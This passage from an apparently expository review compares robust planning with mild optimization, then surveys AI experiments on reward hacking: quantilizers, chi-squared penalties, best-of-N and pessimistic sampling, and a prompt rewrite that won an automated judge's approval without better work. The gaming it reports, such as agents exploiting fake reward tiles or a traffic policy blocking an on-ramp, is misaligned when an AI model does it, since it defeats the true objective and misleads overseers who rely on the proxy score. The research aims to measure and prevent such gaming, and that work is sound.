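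Optimizing fully inside the protected problem saves a robust planner a lot of value when the objective is right, but it gives no protection when the objective is wrong. Suppose that producing the drug company's first raw material pollutes a river, and the company's profit calculation ignores this. Under the nominal plan the company buys none of that material, but under the robust plan it buys 878 kilograms because the material's active content is more reliable.

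## Simulations outside the planning model

How much value a robust plan recovers out of sample depends on whether and how the planner's model is wrong. If the model is right, there is nothing to recover. If it is wrong in a direction the planner foresaw, a robust plan should do relatively well. If the planner estimated it from a handful of observations, it is almost certainly wrong, but in an unknown direction.

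### A reservoir in normal and dry conditions

The 2026 reservoir study by Affognon and colleagues tests the same policies with a correct model and with one that is wrong in a foreseen direction. Weekly water releases generate power, and thermal power stations supply the remaining demand. The reservoir holds about five months of average inflow, and demand peaks in the driest part of the year.

Affognon and colleagues computed three release policies with different values of γ, which sets how far an imagined opponent may distort the inflow forecast. At γ = 0 the operator takes the forecast as given, while γ = 2 is a mild hedge and γ = 5 a strong one. They chose these values before the test, then ran every policy on the same 3,000 simulated inflow histories and scored three years of each. In one version of the simulations, inflow followed the planning model, and in the other, mean dry-season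 inflow was 40% lower.

| Inflow | Policy | Mean yearly cost | Mean cost in the worst tenth of years |
|---|---|---|---|
| As planned | γ = 0 | 0.0749 | 0.319 |
| As planned | γ = 2 | +0.2% | −4.2% |
| As planned | γ = 5 | +4.6% | −11.2% |
| Dry season 40% below plan | γ = 0 | 0.1045 | 0.391 |
| Dry season 40% below plan | γ = 2 | −1.2% | −4.0% |
| Dry season 40% below plan | γ = 5 | −0.4% | −11.5% |

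The percentages are changes from γ = 0 under the same inflow.

When the model is right, the strong hedge has a premium of 4.6% (95% interval about 4.1% to 5.1%). In the dry version, its mean cost is 0.4% lower than the unprotected policy's, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. By the break-even formula given earlier, dry conditions would have to hold about 90% of the time for the strong hedge to pay for itself on average. For the mild hedge, the figure is about 11%, because its premium is tiny and its gain in the dry version is larger than the strong hedge's.

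The strong hedge does much better in bad years. It lowers the mean cost of the worst tenth of years by 11.5% in the dry version and by 11.2% when the model is right. Most of this benefit is therefore protection against bad years that a correct model already predicts, not recovery from model error. When the model is right, this protection raises the average cost of the other nine tenths of years by about 16%.

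A cautious operator values stored water more and so carries more of it into the dry season. Caution raises that value most in the weeks when the reservoir is filling. It changes relatively little during the drought, because the shortage has already arrived.

Affognon and colleagues describe their model as a synthetic benchmark rather than a calibrated reservoir, so these percentages are not estimates for any real dam. The operator in the main test sees each week's inflow before deciding how much to release. In a separate comparison, removing that advantage, which is unrelated to robustness, raised mean cost by 5.8% under normal inflow, more than the strong hedge's whole premium. The dry version also tests the kind of error the hedge is meant to protect against. The researchers did not simulate a wetter world, in which the extra stored water might be worth little.

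### Plans based on a few observations

When data are scarce, there can be a lot of value for robust optimization to recover. Kapteyn, Willcox and Philpott, in *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Engineering Design under Uncertainty*, simulated an engineer who shapes an acoustic horn to reflect as little sound as possible back inside it. The engineer can test each design at only five randomly chosen wave numbers, which correspond to different pitches. The best possible design had an average reflection of 0.029. Over 500 repetitions, the worst 5% of sample-average designs were more than 50% above that, and the worst reached 0.072 because its five wave numbers happened to cluster at one end of the range. The paper reports that robust designs significantly outperformed the sample-average ones in some cases.

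Gotoh and colleagues simulated a shop that buys stock at 2 per unit, sells it at 30, and has data on only 10, 30 or 50 past values of a very uneven demand. In line with their theory, a little robustness made profits much less variable and hardly changed the mean. Each further increase in robustness reduced variability by less and lowered the mean by more.

A study of manufacturing shows how much the choice of comparison can matter. *A Distributionally Robust Optimization Approach to Quick Response Models under Demand Uncertainty* (Papavassilopoulos, Hanasusanto and Wang, 2025) models a firm that buys raw material and makes some stock in advance, then makes more at a higher unit cost once it knows demand. Two robust planners are given ten observations of demand. The Wasserstein planner guards against all distributions close to the observed data. The moment planner guards against all distributions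 that have the same range, the same mean and the same average distance from the mean. The benchmark is a planner who ignores the observations and assumes that every level of demand up to a maximum is equally likely.

When demand really is uniform, the benchmark planner earns the most, the Wasserstein planner chooses nearly the same plan, and the moment planner earns noticeably less. Papavassilopoulos and colleagues call the lost profit the price of robustness, but it is not only a premium for robustness, because the benchmark planner knows the true distribution and the robust planners have to infer it. A non-robust planner who treated the ten observations as the whole distribution would earn about 6% less than the benchmark on average, given the study's prices and an extra cost of 0.1 for each unit made late.

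The comparison overstates the benefit of robustness when demand is not uniform. In one test, demand followed a skewed distribution whose mean was a little over half of what the benchmark planner assumed. At the same extra cost, both robust planners earned about 141% more than the benchmark. Nearly all of that gain comes from using the data. A planner who treated the ten observations as the whole distribution would earn about 135% more than the benchmark, and one who knew the true distribution would earn about 148% more.

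Papavassilopoulos and colleagues make a fairer comparison in their appendix, which tests a sample-average planner alongside the two robust ones as data accumulate. Demand in these simulations follows a different skewed distribution. With very few observations, the moment planner earned the most, because a mean and a typical deviation are easier to estimate than a whole distribution. The other two planners overtook it as the data grew. The moment planner still guards against every distribution with the same mean and typical deviation, however much data it has, so its premium never disappears.

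The Wasserstein planner, whose uncertainty set shrinks as observations come in, earned more than the sample-average planner at every sample size. This is the clearest sign in these tests that robustness can raise the mean, but it comes from only one demand distribution and 50 repetitions at each sample size. Lam's theorem implies that such gains become negligible in large samples.

Fonseca and Junca (2025), in *Scenario-based Regularization*, report a result that looks stronger. Their retailer orders five products based on 50 observations of demand. They prove that, under their cost assumptions, the standard robust method of guarding against every distribution within a certain distance of the data adds the same amount to every plan's worst-case cost, so the retailer orders exactly what a sample-average planner would. Instead, they penalize plans whose cost is sensitive to changes in demand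 in a few representative scenarios. In the vast majority of 200 simulated data sets, the penalized plan had a lower mean cost. It also had a smaller tail gap, the difference between its mean cost in the worst 5% of cases and its overall mean cost.

However, for each data set Fonseca and Junca picked the penalty strength that gave the lowest mean cost in the test itself, which no real planner could do. Their range of penalties starts at zero, which gives the sample-average plan, so the chosen plan could never have a higher mean cost than that plan. Suppose a penalty lowers the cost by 1 in half of the data sets and raises it by 1 in the other half. A planner who always applies it gains nothing on average, but one who decides after seeing the results gains 0.5. The smaller tail gap is better evidence, since they did not select for it directly.

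### Tests on historical data

In a historical test, errors caused by the planner's limited data are hard to separate from errors caused by any later changes in the world. Gotoh and colleagues chose portfolios of ten US industries using 50 months of returns ending in June 1972. They tested the portfolios on three later 50-month periods, the last ending in March 1985. They scored the results by expected utility, which gives a loss more weight than an equal gain.

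In all three periods, greater robustness meant lower mean utility and less variation, so no level of robustness made up for its premium in mean utility. The size of the loss depended on the robustness parameter δ. Based on resampling of the original 50 months, Gotoh and colleagues judged values between 2 and 5 to be reasonable. The usual confidence levels of 90% to 99% correspond to values of 30 to 33, where the loss of utility was substantial.

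Robustness did less damage in Gotoh and colleagues' medical example, a classifier that predicts whether a breast tumour is cancerous. They fitted it to 285 cases and tested it on the other 284, scoring it by the probability it gave to each correct diagnosis. A small amount of robustness made the scores considerably more even from case to case and barely changed their average.

Fonseca and Junca tested portfolios of 23 large American companies in two bad years for the stock market. They fitted one set of portfolios to returns from 2021 and tested it on 2022, using the worst days of 2020 as the scenarios to guard against. They fitted another to returns from 2007 and tested it on the crash of 2008, with scenarios from 2006, when the market never fell by more than 2% in a day. In both test years, their method's portfolios had lower expected cost and lower tail risk than the sample-average portfolio.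 A standard robust method that did not use the scenarios did even better in 2008, which Fonseca and Junca attribute to the mild losses of 2006.

These results are weak evidence about the premium. The expected cost includes a term roughly ten times the average loss on the worst 5% of days, so a portfolio with a lower cost may not have a higher return. Caution was also likely to help in 2008 and 2022, and a test in a rising market might have shown a loss. Fonseca and Junca plot the results for a range of settings without committing to one beforehand.

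In *Robust equity portfolio performance*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2017) ran a much longer test with rules fixed in advance. They rebuilt portfolios of 49 US industries every month from 1980 to 2014, using only the previous one or two years of returns, and sized their uncertainty sets by a 95% confidence rule. They compared robust portfolios with ordinary optimized ones, with the market index and with an equal split among the industries, which requires no estimates. They conclude that robust portfolios were better at reducing worst-case losses and allocated risk efficiently. This is again mainly an advantage in bad times, and the 35 years include both the dot-com collapse and the 2008 financial crisis.

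### Recovery in the mean and in the tail

A robust plan fairly reliably reduces bad outcomes or makes results less variable, even when the model is right. It recovers mean performance much less dependably. Recovery seems most likely when the hedge is mild, as in the dry reservoir, or when data are scarce and the uncertainty set shrinks as more arrive, as with the Wasserstein planner. Scarce data are not enough on their own, since robustness lowered mean utility in every period for the portfolios of Gotoh and colleagues, even though 50 months is a short record for ten industries.

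The published record probably makes recovery look more common than it is. Several of these researchers tested methods they had developed themselves, and they chose the errors to simulate. All the tests are also simulations or replays of past data, and none of the researchers followed a robust plan that an investor or grid operator was using.

### Why these tests can measure recovery

All these researchers scored their plans by the same objective they had optimized them for. Affognon and colleagues changed the inflow but kept the same cost formula, apart from a small approximation in the planning stage. Any money a cautious operator saves in a drought therefore appears in the total.

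A harm missing from the formula, like the drug company's river pollution in the earlier example, would not appear in the results. The reservoir model leaves out environmental flows, the water that has to stay in a river to keep its ecosystem healthy. If holding water back before the dry season killed fish, every figure in the table would be the same, and simulating more inflow histories would not reveal the problem.

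Mild optimization is meant to reduce harms of this kind, so researchers can measure how much it recovers only with a second score that includes the harm. Papavassilopoulos and colleagues come closest to such a test because they measured waste as well as profit. A firm that pursues only profit may produce more waste when it can make some of its stock late, since raw material is then more useful to it. With uniform demand and the same costs as before, this option raises the maximum profit by about 1% and the waste per unit sold by about 10%.

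In the test where the robust planners earned 141% more than the benchmark, the Wasserstein planner also wasted 67% less per unit sold and the moment planner 77% less. Neither was instructed to limit waste. They wasted less because the benchmark planner had overestimated demand, so correcting the error meant ordering less. If it had underestimated demand, correcting the error would have meant ordering more and probably wasting more.

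Papavassilopoulos and colleagues then added a limit on waste to the robust planners' problem. With ten observations of demand, the waste ratio in the test stayed below every limit they tried, although the strictest limit significantly reduced the moment planner's profit. A planner can impose such a limit only on a harm that someone has thought to measure.

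## Experiments with AI systems that optimize a flawed objective less hard

In a simulated task, researchers can give an AI system a proxy to optimize and judge the system by a true objective that it never sees. Most tests of robust plans lack this second score.

A maximizer and a mild optimizer can each optimize either the true objective or a proxy, which gives four possible runs. If both optimize the true objective, the maximizer's lead is the correct-objective cost. If both optimize the proxy, the mild optimizer's lead on the true objective is what it recovers minus what it loses by optimizing less hard. To separate the gain from the loss, a study needs a control run in which the mild optimizer optimizes the true objective, but published experiments tend to leave that run out.

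### Early tests of quantilizers

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) describes an early test on a small grid where one tile displays a high reward that isn't real. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, got stuck on that tile, with an average displayed reward of 0.92 and a true reward of 0.009. A quantilizing agent earned a similar displayed reward and a much higher true reward, though its results varied much more. Adding more tiles with real rewards helped the quantilizer a great deal and Q-learning hardly at all, which is consistent with the idea that quantilizers do best where good outcomes are common.

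Carey's 2019 experiments used three harder tasks and human demonstrations.

| Task | Proxy | True objective | What the maximizer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Distance to the right | Reach the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
| Hopper | Average forward lean | Stay up and move forward | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | Game score | Game score minus a penalty for trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

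In all three tasks, quantilizers beat the maximizer on the true objective, but only the 0.01-quantilizer in Hopper clearly beat imitating all the demonstrations. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

Scarce data may explain part of this. Mountain Car had 901 demonstrations and Video Pinball had 380, so q = 0.01 leaves only about nine and four to learn from, respectively, compared with 38 in Hopper. In Video Pinball, lowering q didn't clearly raise the proxy score, which means the experiment barely varied how hard the system optimized.

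Carey chose a learning method for Mountain Car that performs well when it maximizes the true objective, so the maximizer's failure there came from the proxy. The results are evidence that a quantilizer can avoid a bad proxy's worst effects. They don't show how much worse than a maximizer it would perform with a good proxy, because Carey didn't train a quantilizer on the true objective in any task.

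### What makes a proxy usable

Leaning forward, the Hopper proxy, correlated with better performance in the human demonstrations, and the correlation broke down only when a system optimized for the lean itself. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, base their definition of reward hacking on this pattern. They count a proxy as reasonable if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that a base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

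Laidlaw and colleagues' definition puts no limit on how wrong the proxy can be in states the base policy rarely reaches. Robust models of reward error, such as the one by Derman and colleagues, usually assume that the error never exceeds some constant, which Laidlaw and colleagues find unrealistic. In their traffic simulation, the proxy is the average speed of all cars and the true reward is a short average commute. A controlled car can raise the average speed by stopping on a highway on-ramp, because the cars already on the highway then don't have to let anyone in. The cars behind it wait forever, so the true reward can fall without limit while the proxy stays high. Human drivers almost never do this, so average speed still correlates well with short commutes in ordinary traffic.

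A correlation is enough to guarantee something about a new policy, provided the policy stays close to the base. Let ΔP be the new policy's gain in proxy reward over the base policy and ΔT its gain in true reward, each in standard deviations under the base policy. Then

$$\Delta T \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\Delta P - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

where χ² (chi-squared) measures departure from the base policy. It is the average, over the states and actions the new policy visits, of how many times more often it visits them than the base policy does, minus one.

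The bound follows from splitting the proxy into r times the true reward and a remainder. Under the base policy, the remainder is uncorrelated with the true reward and has a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a new policy can raise the remainder's average by at most that standard deviation times √χ². In the worst case, that much of the policy's proxy gain comes from the remainder, and only the rest reflects true reward.

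For a quantilizer choosing a single action, χ² is 1/q − 1. Suppose the proxy is normally distributed and has a correlation of 0.9 with the true reward. The true gain is then at least 0.40 standard deviations for a 0.5-quantilizer and at least 0.50 for a 0.1-quantilizer. For a 0.01-quantilizer the lower bound is −1.86, so even a correlation of 0.9 does not rule out a large loss.

Laidlaw and colleagues turn the bound into a training method that maximizes the proxy minus λ√χ², where λ is √(1 − r²) times the proxy's standard deviation, so a better proxy gets a lighter penalty. Developers commonly use a KL penalty instead when they train language models on human preferences. Chi-squared grows much faster than KL divergence when the policy does something very unusual. The new penalty also applies to the states a policy reaches, while the usual one compares only the actions it takes in each state.

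The difference matters in long tasks. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step differs little from the base policy in any single action, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalties on actions alone can almost never guarantee an improvement in true reward.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) applies the same idea by training the policy that does best under the worst reward function with the given correlation to the proxy, instead of adding a penalty. This is the robust planner's calculation from operations research, but it defines the uncertainty set by correlation instead of by the size of the error.

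### Four tasks with a hidden true reward

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their penalty on the traffic and diabetes simulations, a pandemic simulation and a small language model. In the pandemic task, the policy sets lockdown levels, and the proxy omits the political cost of some decisions. In the diabetes task, the true reward measures the patient's health risk, while the proxy prioritizes saving money on insulin. The base policy imitates a standard model of human driving in the traffic task, a mix of real and hand-written government strategies in the pandemic task, and an existing insulin controller in the diabetes task. For the language model, the proxy is a reward model with 70 million parameters, and a much larger reward model stands in for the true reward.

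The table gives median true reward over five training runs, with traffic and diabetes in thousands. Higher is better.

| Policy | Traffic | Pandemic | Diabetes | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Maximizes the proxy | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| Proxy with KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Proxy with chi-squared penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 |
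| Maximizes the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not run |

Maximizing the proxy was disastrous in every task, and the chi-squared penalty prevented this each time. It also beat the base policy, which is more impressive, since simply keeping the base policy would have avoided disaster too. In the traffic and diabetes tasks, the penalty achieved about 85% of the improvement over the base policy that training on the true reward did. In the pandemic task, it achieved only 11%, while the best of the other penalties achieved about 21%.

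The policy in the bottom row has no penalty, so it can't serve as the missing control. The gap between it and the penalized policy combines two shortfalls, one from the proxy's errors and one from optimizing less hard. In the pandemic task the gap is 8.5 points. The proxy may have misdirected the policy by ignoring political costs, or the best policy may be so unlike anything governments did that a policy tied to their behaviour could never match it, even with the right objective. Applying the same penalty to the true reward would have shown how much each contributed.

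The bottom row isn't a reliable upper bound either. In a fifth task, a small grid where a robot waters tomatoes, the penalized policy scored 9.17 and the policy trained directly on the true reward scored 8.54, presumably because that training failed to find the best policy.

Choosing the size of the penalty is also difficult. Laidlaw and colleagues report the best of the settings they tried, judged by true reward, which designers with a real system can't observe. In traffic, a penalty a quarter as strong as the best one gave a median of −54.35, nearly as bad as no penalty. In diabetes, the best setting gave −47.5, one five times stronger gave −113.3, and one twenty times weaker gave −164.0. The base policy scored −72.6, so the strongest penalty did worse than no training at all, though in theory it should have kept the policy close to the base. The method has to use a second neural network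 to estimate how far the policy has moved from the base, and errors in that estimate or in the training itself may explain the result.

The language-model result is modest by comparison. The penalty prevented a fall of about 7 points but improved on the base model by only 0.57. Another language model, used to compare answers, chose the chi-squared version over the base model about 53% of the time, with little variation between training runs. The KL version had a median of 51.5%, but one of its five runs won only 12% of comparisons. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't train on the larger reward model because they found that enough optimization could exploit it too, so the "true" reward in this task is also a proxy.

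### Drawing more answers from a language model

Best-of-N sampling requires no training. As an earlier section explained, it loses little when the score is right, and the loss shrinks as N grows. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when the score is wrong.

They measure a reward model's error by ε, its root-mean-square error over answers the base model would normally give. They also need a measure C of how hard the goal is to reach from the base model. For a policy that answers a question correctly every time, choosing evenly among the base model's correct answers, C is 1/p, where p is the base model's chance of a correct answer. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, best-of-N falls short of such a policy by at most about

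$$\frac{C\,\log(1/\varepsilon)}{N} \;+\; \varepsilon\sqrt{N}$$

ignoring constant factors. The first term falls as N grows, because more draws are more likely to include a good answer. The second term rises because the N-fold cap described earlier lets the average squared error of the chosen answer become up to N times larger, and its root up to √N times larger.

Suppose ε is 0.01, the base model is right a tenth of the time, and all the constants are 1. The bound is about 0.56 for 100 draws and 0.31 for 440, which is close to the N that minimizes it. For 10,000 draws it is about 1, which guarantees nothing. Huang and colleagues prove that the rising term reflects a real loss, since for any large N some reward models make best-of-N perform about as badly as the bound allows.

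Their alternative separates the number of draws from how greedily the system chooses. It draws N answers and uses their scores to calculate a cutoff. It then goes through the answers and accepts each with a probability proportional to how far its score is above the cutoff, stopping at the first one it accepts. Raising a setting called β makes the system more cautious by lowering the cutoff, so that answers with middling scores can also be accepted. In effect, the system maximizes the score minus a chi-squared penalty, without any retraining. With β fixed, drawing more answers makes the result more accurate but not greedier, so the guarantee doesn't get worse. In the example above, the best β gives a bound of about 0.09.

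Huang and colleagues tested both methods on school mathematics problems (GSM8K), harder mathematics problems (MATH), and college questions in mathematics and chemistry (MMLU). The true objective was a correct final answer, and the proxy was one of four reward models. The table shows some results for Mistral-7B, a small language model from 2023, as relative changes from its normal accuracy. Best-of-N used 8,192 draws.

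| Test | Reward model | Best-of-N | Pessimistic version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | OASST (the smallest) | −12% | +4% |
| MATH | OASST | −20% | +10% |
| GSM8K | ARMO (the largest) | +64% | +53% |
| MATH | ARMO | +102% | +91% |

Searching hard for a high score made the answers worse than taking the first one when the reward model was poor, but plain best-of-N did better when the reward model was good. The pattern holds across the paper's 44 combinations of language model, test and reward model. Plain best-of-N did better in only 1 of the 22 combinations with the two smaller reward models, but in 14 of the 22 with the two larger ones. Many of the differences are smaller than their standard errors.

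The comparison also favours the pessimistic version, because Huang and colleagues report it at its best β while holding best-of-N at 8,192 draws. They found that the two methods perform similarly when N is also well chosen. They suspect this is because an answer in these tests is either right or wrong, and they expect a larger difference in tasks with finer grades of quality, such as judging whole proofs.

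The results with good reward models come closest to measuring what weaker optimization loses when the objective is correct. On GSM8K with ARMO, the pessimistic version lost about 6% of the accuracy that best-of-N achieved. But ARMO still makes mistakes, so the 6% is the loss from caution minus whatever accuracy caution recovered. All of these comparisons used a learned reward model for scoring, whereas a control run would have used the answer key.

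### Noise added for privacy

In *Privacy Without Regret*, Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury (2026) arrived at mild optimization while working on privacy. Reward models are trained on people's private judgements, and an outsider who sees enough of a model's choices might work out some of those judgements. To prevent this, they add random noise to each answer's score before picking the highest. With a particular noise distribution and many draws, the result is the same as the KL-penalized rule, with the amount of noise as the temperature. A second method adds noise to the pessimistic sampler of Huang and colleagues.

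Jain and colleagues prove that privacy can require no more noise than the amount that already gives the best guarantee against reward-model errors. Their proof compares upper limits on the loss, so the noise could still reduce accuracy.

In tests with Phi-3-Mini, another small language model, and 4,096 draws per question, the simple noisy method beat plain best-of-N in 5 of 12 combinations of benchmark and reward model and did worse in the other 7. With the weakest reward model on GSM8K, noise turned a 5.2% fall in accuracy into a 0.3% rise. With the reward model that worked best on MATH, noise reduced the improvement from 10.8% to 9.1%. The noisy version of the pessimistic sampler beat the simple noisy method in every combination, and on GSM8K it kept between 84% and 98% of the improvement that the sampler achieved without noise.

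Readers should be wary of all these percentages. Jain and colleagues followed the set-up of Huang and colleagues but got the opposite result for Phi-3-Mini on the MMLU questions with a Llama-based reward model. Best-of-N raised accuracy by 25% in the earlier study and lowered it by 13% in the later one. The gap is far larger than the standard errors allow, and the smaller number of draws in the later study doesn't obviously explain it. Details such as how the researchers worded the prompts or read off the answers may matter more than the difference between mild and strong optimization.

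### Limited optimization that ends below the start

The guarantees for mild methods depend on the base policy, and a small example shows how they can fail. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, compares reward hacking through retraining a language model, selecting among its answers, and rewriting its prompt. In one real case, a new prompt raised the rate at which an automated judge approved the system's explanations from 23% to 80%. The prompt had made the system use vocabulary that the judge tended to approve, but the system's precision at identifying defects hadn't changed.

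The comparison itself is an exact calculation with five possible outputs, not an experiment with a language model.

| Output | Base probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The base policy's average true reward is 0.31. Proxy A overrates two rare outputs, the kind of error that mild optimization should handle well. Proxy B overrates a worthless output that the base policy already produces half the time.

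As a stand-in for prompt rewriting, Wahi uses a rule that can shift probability only along one fixed direction, towards c, d and e or back towards a, and only by a limited amount. Under proxy A, this rule ends with a true reward of 0.60, while best-of-N peaks at 0.68 and then falls towards 0.10 as N grows. Under proxy B, the rule's true reward ends at 0.04, far below where it started, while its proxy score rises to 0.87.

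Limiting the optimization doesn't help under proxy B because the harmful output is already common, so a system has to change very little to produce it more often. Taylor's guarantee formally covers this case but is worthless, because the proxy overrates the base policy's average output by 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the limit on harm gets even weaker as q falls.

Applying the definition from Laidlaw and colleagues would have revealed the problem in advance, because under the base policy proxy A has a correlation of 0.93 with the true reward and proxy B has a correlation of −0.43. Designers could detect a proxy like B by having people carefully grade a sample of ordinary outputs. The same check would do little to find the errors in proxy A, since outputs d and e together make up only 4% of what the base policy produces. Mild optimization and ordinary checking therefore guard against different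 errors, so a system that relies on mild optimization still needs ordinary checking.

Wahi also shows that distance from the base policy alone is a poor measure of danger. In another small example, the policies that can move furthest from the base have a smaller possible gap between proxy and true reward than policies that stay much closer, because the distant ones move away from the overrated output.

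### The missing control run

None of these studies of flawed proxies, from Carey's to Wahi's, reports what the mild method achieves when it optimizes the true objective, so none measures the correct-objective cost. In some cases that cost can be calculated.

Wahi's example is the easiest because all its inputs are known. The table below gives the average true reward for several methods. The first column of results shows the control run, and the other two show runs that use the flawed proxies.

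| Method | Scored by true reward | Scored by proxy A | Scored by proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizer | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| KL penalty, temperature 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Best of 8 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| 0.125-quantilizer | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.00 |
| Restricted rule | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.04 |

With proxy A, the last three methods perform similarly, each beating the maximizer by between 0.5 and 0.63. With the correct objective, however, best-of-8 loses 0.10, the restricted rule loses 0.29 and the quantilizer loses nothing. The quantilizer samples from the top 12.5% of the base distribution, and the best output alone makes up 16%, so it always picks that output.

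The control run also changes the explanation for each method's shortfall under proxy A. The restricted rule ends 0.30 below the best possible result, nearly all because of its own limits, since it would do hardly any better with a perfect proxy. Improving it would therefore require relaxing the restriction. The quantilizer ends 0.17 below the best possible result, entirely because of the proxy's errors, so improving it would require fixing the proxy.

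A control run for the pessimistic sampler of Huang and colleagues would score a correct answer 1 and any other answer 0. Suppose the base model answers a question correctly with probability p, and the system can draw enough answers. The sampler is then right every time if β is no larger than p, and its accuracy is p + p(1 − p)/β if β is larger. The table uses β = 0.05.

| Base model's accuracy on a question | Best-of-N, 8,192 draws | Pessimistic version |
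|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 2% | 100% | 41% |
| 0.1% | 99.97% | 2.1% |

The sampler loses nothing on questions the base model gets right fairly often and nearly everything on the hardest ones. An average over a whole test would therefore depend mostly on how many very hard questions the test contained. These studies use reward models with their own scales, so this β doesn't correspond to any of their settings.

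The chi-squared penalty can also forfeit much of the possible improvement if a designer underrates the proxy. Suppose a system makes a single decision, scores are normally distributed, and the designer sets the penalty for a correlation of 0.9 between the proxy and the true objective when the proxy is in fact perfect. The penalized system then averages 1.5 standard deviations above the base policy, less than a third of the 4.9 that the best of a million draws would average. If the correlation really were 0.9, the same policy would guarantee a true gain of at least 0.7.

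These calculations assume simple distributions and perfect training, so they can't replace measurements, which would take little extra work in most of these set-ups. Laidlaw and colleagues already had the true reward, the penalty and the training code for the traffic, pandemic and diabetes tasks, and needed only to combine them. The teams that tested language models had an answer key for every question.

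## Costs measured where the model is right and the search stops short

None of the AI experiments tested a mild optimizer on the correct objective, but planners in other fields often do something similar. They keep the model and the objective fixed, accept a result a little below the best one, and record the difference. This is closer to mild optimization with a correct objective than robust planning is, because a robust planner still searches as hard as possible.

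### Power systems that cost slightly more than the cheapest

Energy researchers use models that choose how much of each technology to build so that a power system meets demand at the lowest cost. In *The Near-Optimal Feasible Space of a Renewable Power System Model*, Neumann and Brown (2019) asked how much a system could differ from the cheapest one if it cost a little more. Their model divides Europe into 100 regions and covers a full year in two-hour steps. The cheapest system with no greenhouse gas emissions costs €246 billion a year and gets a little over half its electricity from offshore wind and about a quarter from onshore wind.

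They then turned the cost into a limit. If f* is the lowest cost and ε the allowance, an acceptable plan x must satisfy

$$f(x) \le (1+\varepsilon)\,f^*$$

Within that limit, they had the solver find the largest and smallest possible amount of each technology.

| Extra cost | What becomes possible |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | Roughly 200 GW more or less onshore wind, or 150 GW more or less offshore wind |
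| 1% | A third less solar |
| 4% | No onshore wind |
| 7.5% | No offshore wind |
| 10% | No solar |

A cost allowance of 0.5% is about €1.2 billion a year. Even with a 10% allowance, the system still needs more than 500 GW of wind, two-thirds of the amount in the cheapest plan. Under a looser target of cutting emissions by 95%, any single country could do without any one generation or storage technology at an extra cost of at most 5%.

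Other researchers have since mapped near-optimal plans in the same way. *Revealing design archetypes and flexibility in e-molecule import pathways* (2025), for example, uses an allowance of 10% and also finds many structurally different designs with similar costs.

The researchers choose the percentages in the table, which set how much to give up, as the designer of a satisficer does. They then measure the variety of plans this allows. To estimate a quantilizer's loss, they would also need to know how common such plans are in its base distribution, which the table doesn't show.

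### How common the near-optimal plans are

The ranges are wide, but the nearly optimal plans could still be a tiny share of all plans. *Broad Ranges of Investment Configurations for Renewable Power Systems* (2021) cautions that this kind of analysis explores only one technology at a time. The resulting ranges don't measure what share of all plans is nearly optimal.

Suppose a plan has eight adjustable quantities, as many as the technology groups that Neumann and Brown pushed to their extremes. Each can vary from −1 to 1, and the cheapest plan sets them all to 0. The extra cost of any other plan is 4% times the sum of the eight distances from 0. If an extra cost of up to 4% is allowed, any one quantity can go all the way to either end while the others stay at 0, but only one in 40,320 of all possible plans is within the allowance.

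If the base distribution covered all these plans evenly, a random plan would cost on average 16% more than the cheapest. A 0.01-quantilizer would lose about 7.5%. To stay within the allowance on every draw, a quantilizer would need a q of 1/40,320, and it would then lose 3.6% on average.

Measuring the share in a real energy model would take more work than mapping the extremes. *Modeling all alternative solutions for highly renewable energy systems* (2020) comes closest. It maps the boundary of the near-optimal region and samples plans from inside it. If the samples are spread evenly, they are what a quantilizer would draw from a uniform base distribution. To find q, a researcher would still have to compare the size of the near-optimal region with that of the region containing every workable plan.

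An even spread is also a poor description of what people would build. *G-ORACLE* (2026), a paper on exploring near-optimal plans faster, cites a historical study by Trutnevyte, which found that a national electricity system had developed very differently from its cheapest path. If that is typical, plans within a few percent of the lowest cost may be rare among human plans, and a quantilizer that samples from human plans would need a small q to reach them.

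Neumann and Brown also measured how evenly electricity generation is spread across regions relative to demand, which their objective leaves out. The cheapest plans became less even as the emissions target tightened. Much more even plans were available for a limited extra cost, mainly ones with fewer new power lines. Within the same cost allowance, plans with as little storage as possible tended to be less even.

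Planners who care about regional balance can search within the allowance for the most even plan. But if onshore turbines caused serious damage that nobody had noticed, a 0.5% allowance would permit a plan with 200 GW more of them.

### What grid operators gained from better solvers

Electricity scheduling provides evidence about searches that actually stop short. Each day a grid operator decides which power stations to run in each hour, a problem called unit commitment. For years operators used Lagrangian relaxation, which puts a price on shared requirements such as meeting demand, schedules each station separately at those prices, and then repairs the combined schedule. Newer mixed-integer solvers search for a whole schedule at once and also calculate a lower limit on the cost of any schedule. The gap is the difference between that limit and the cost of the best schedule found so far. Operators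 usually stop the search when the gap is small enough or time runs out.

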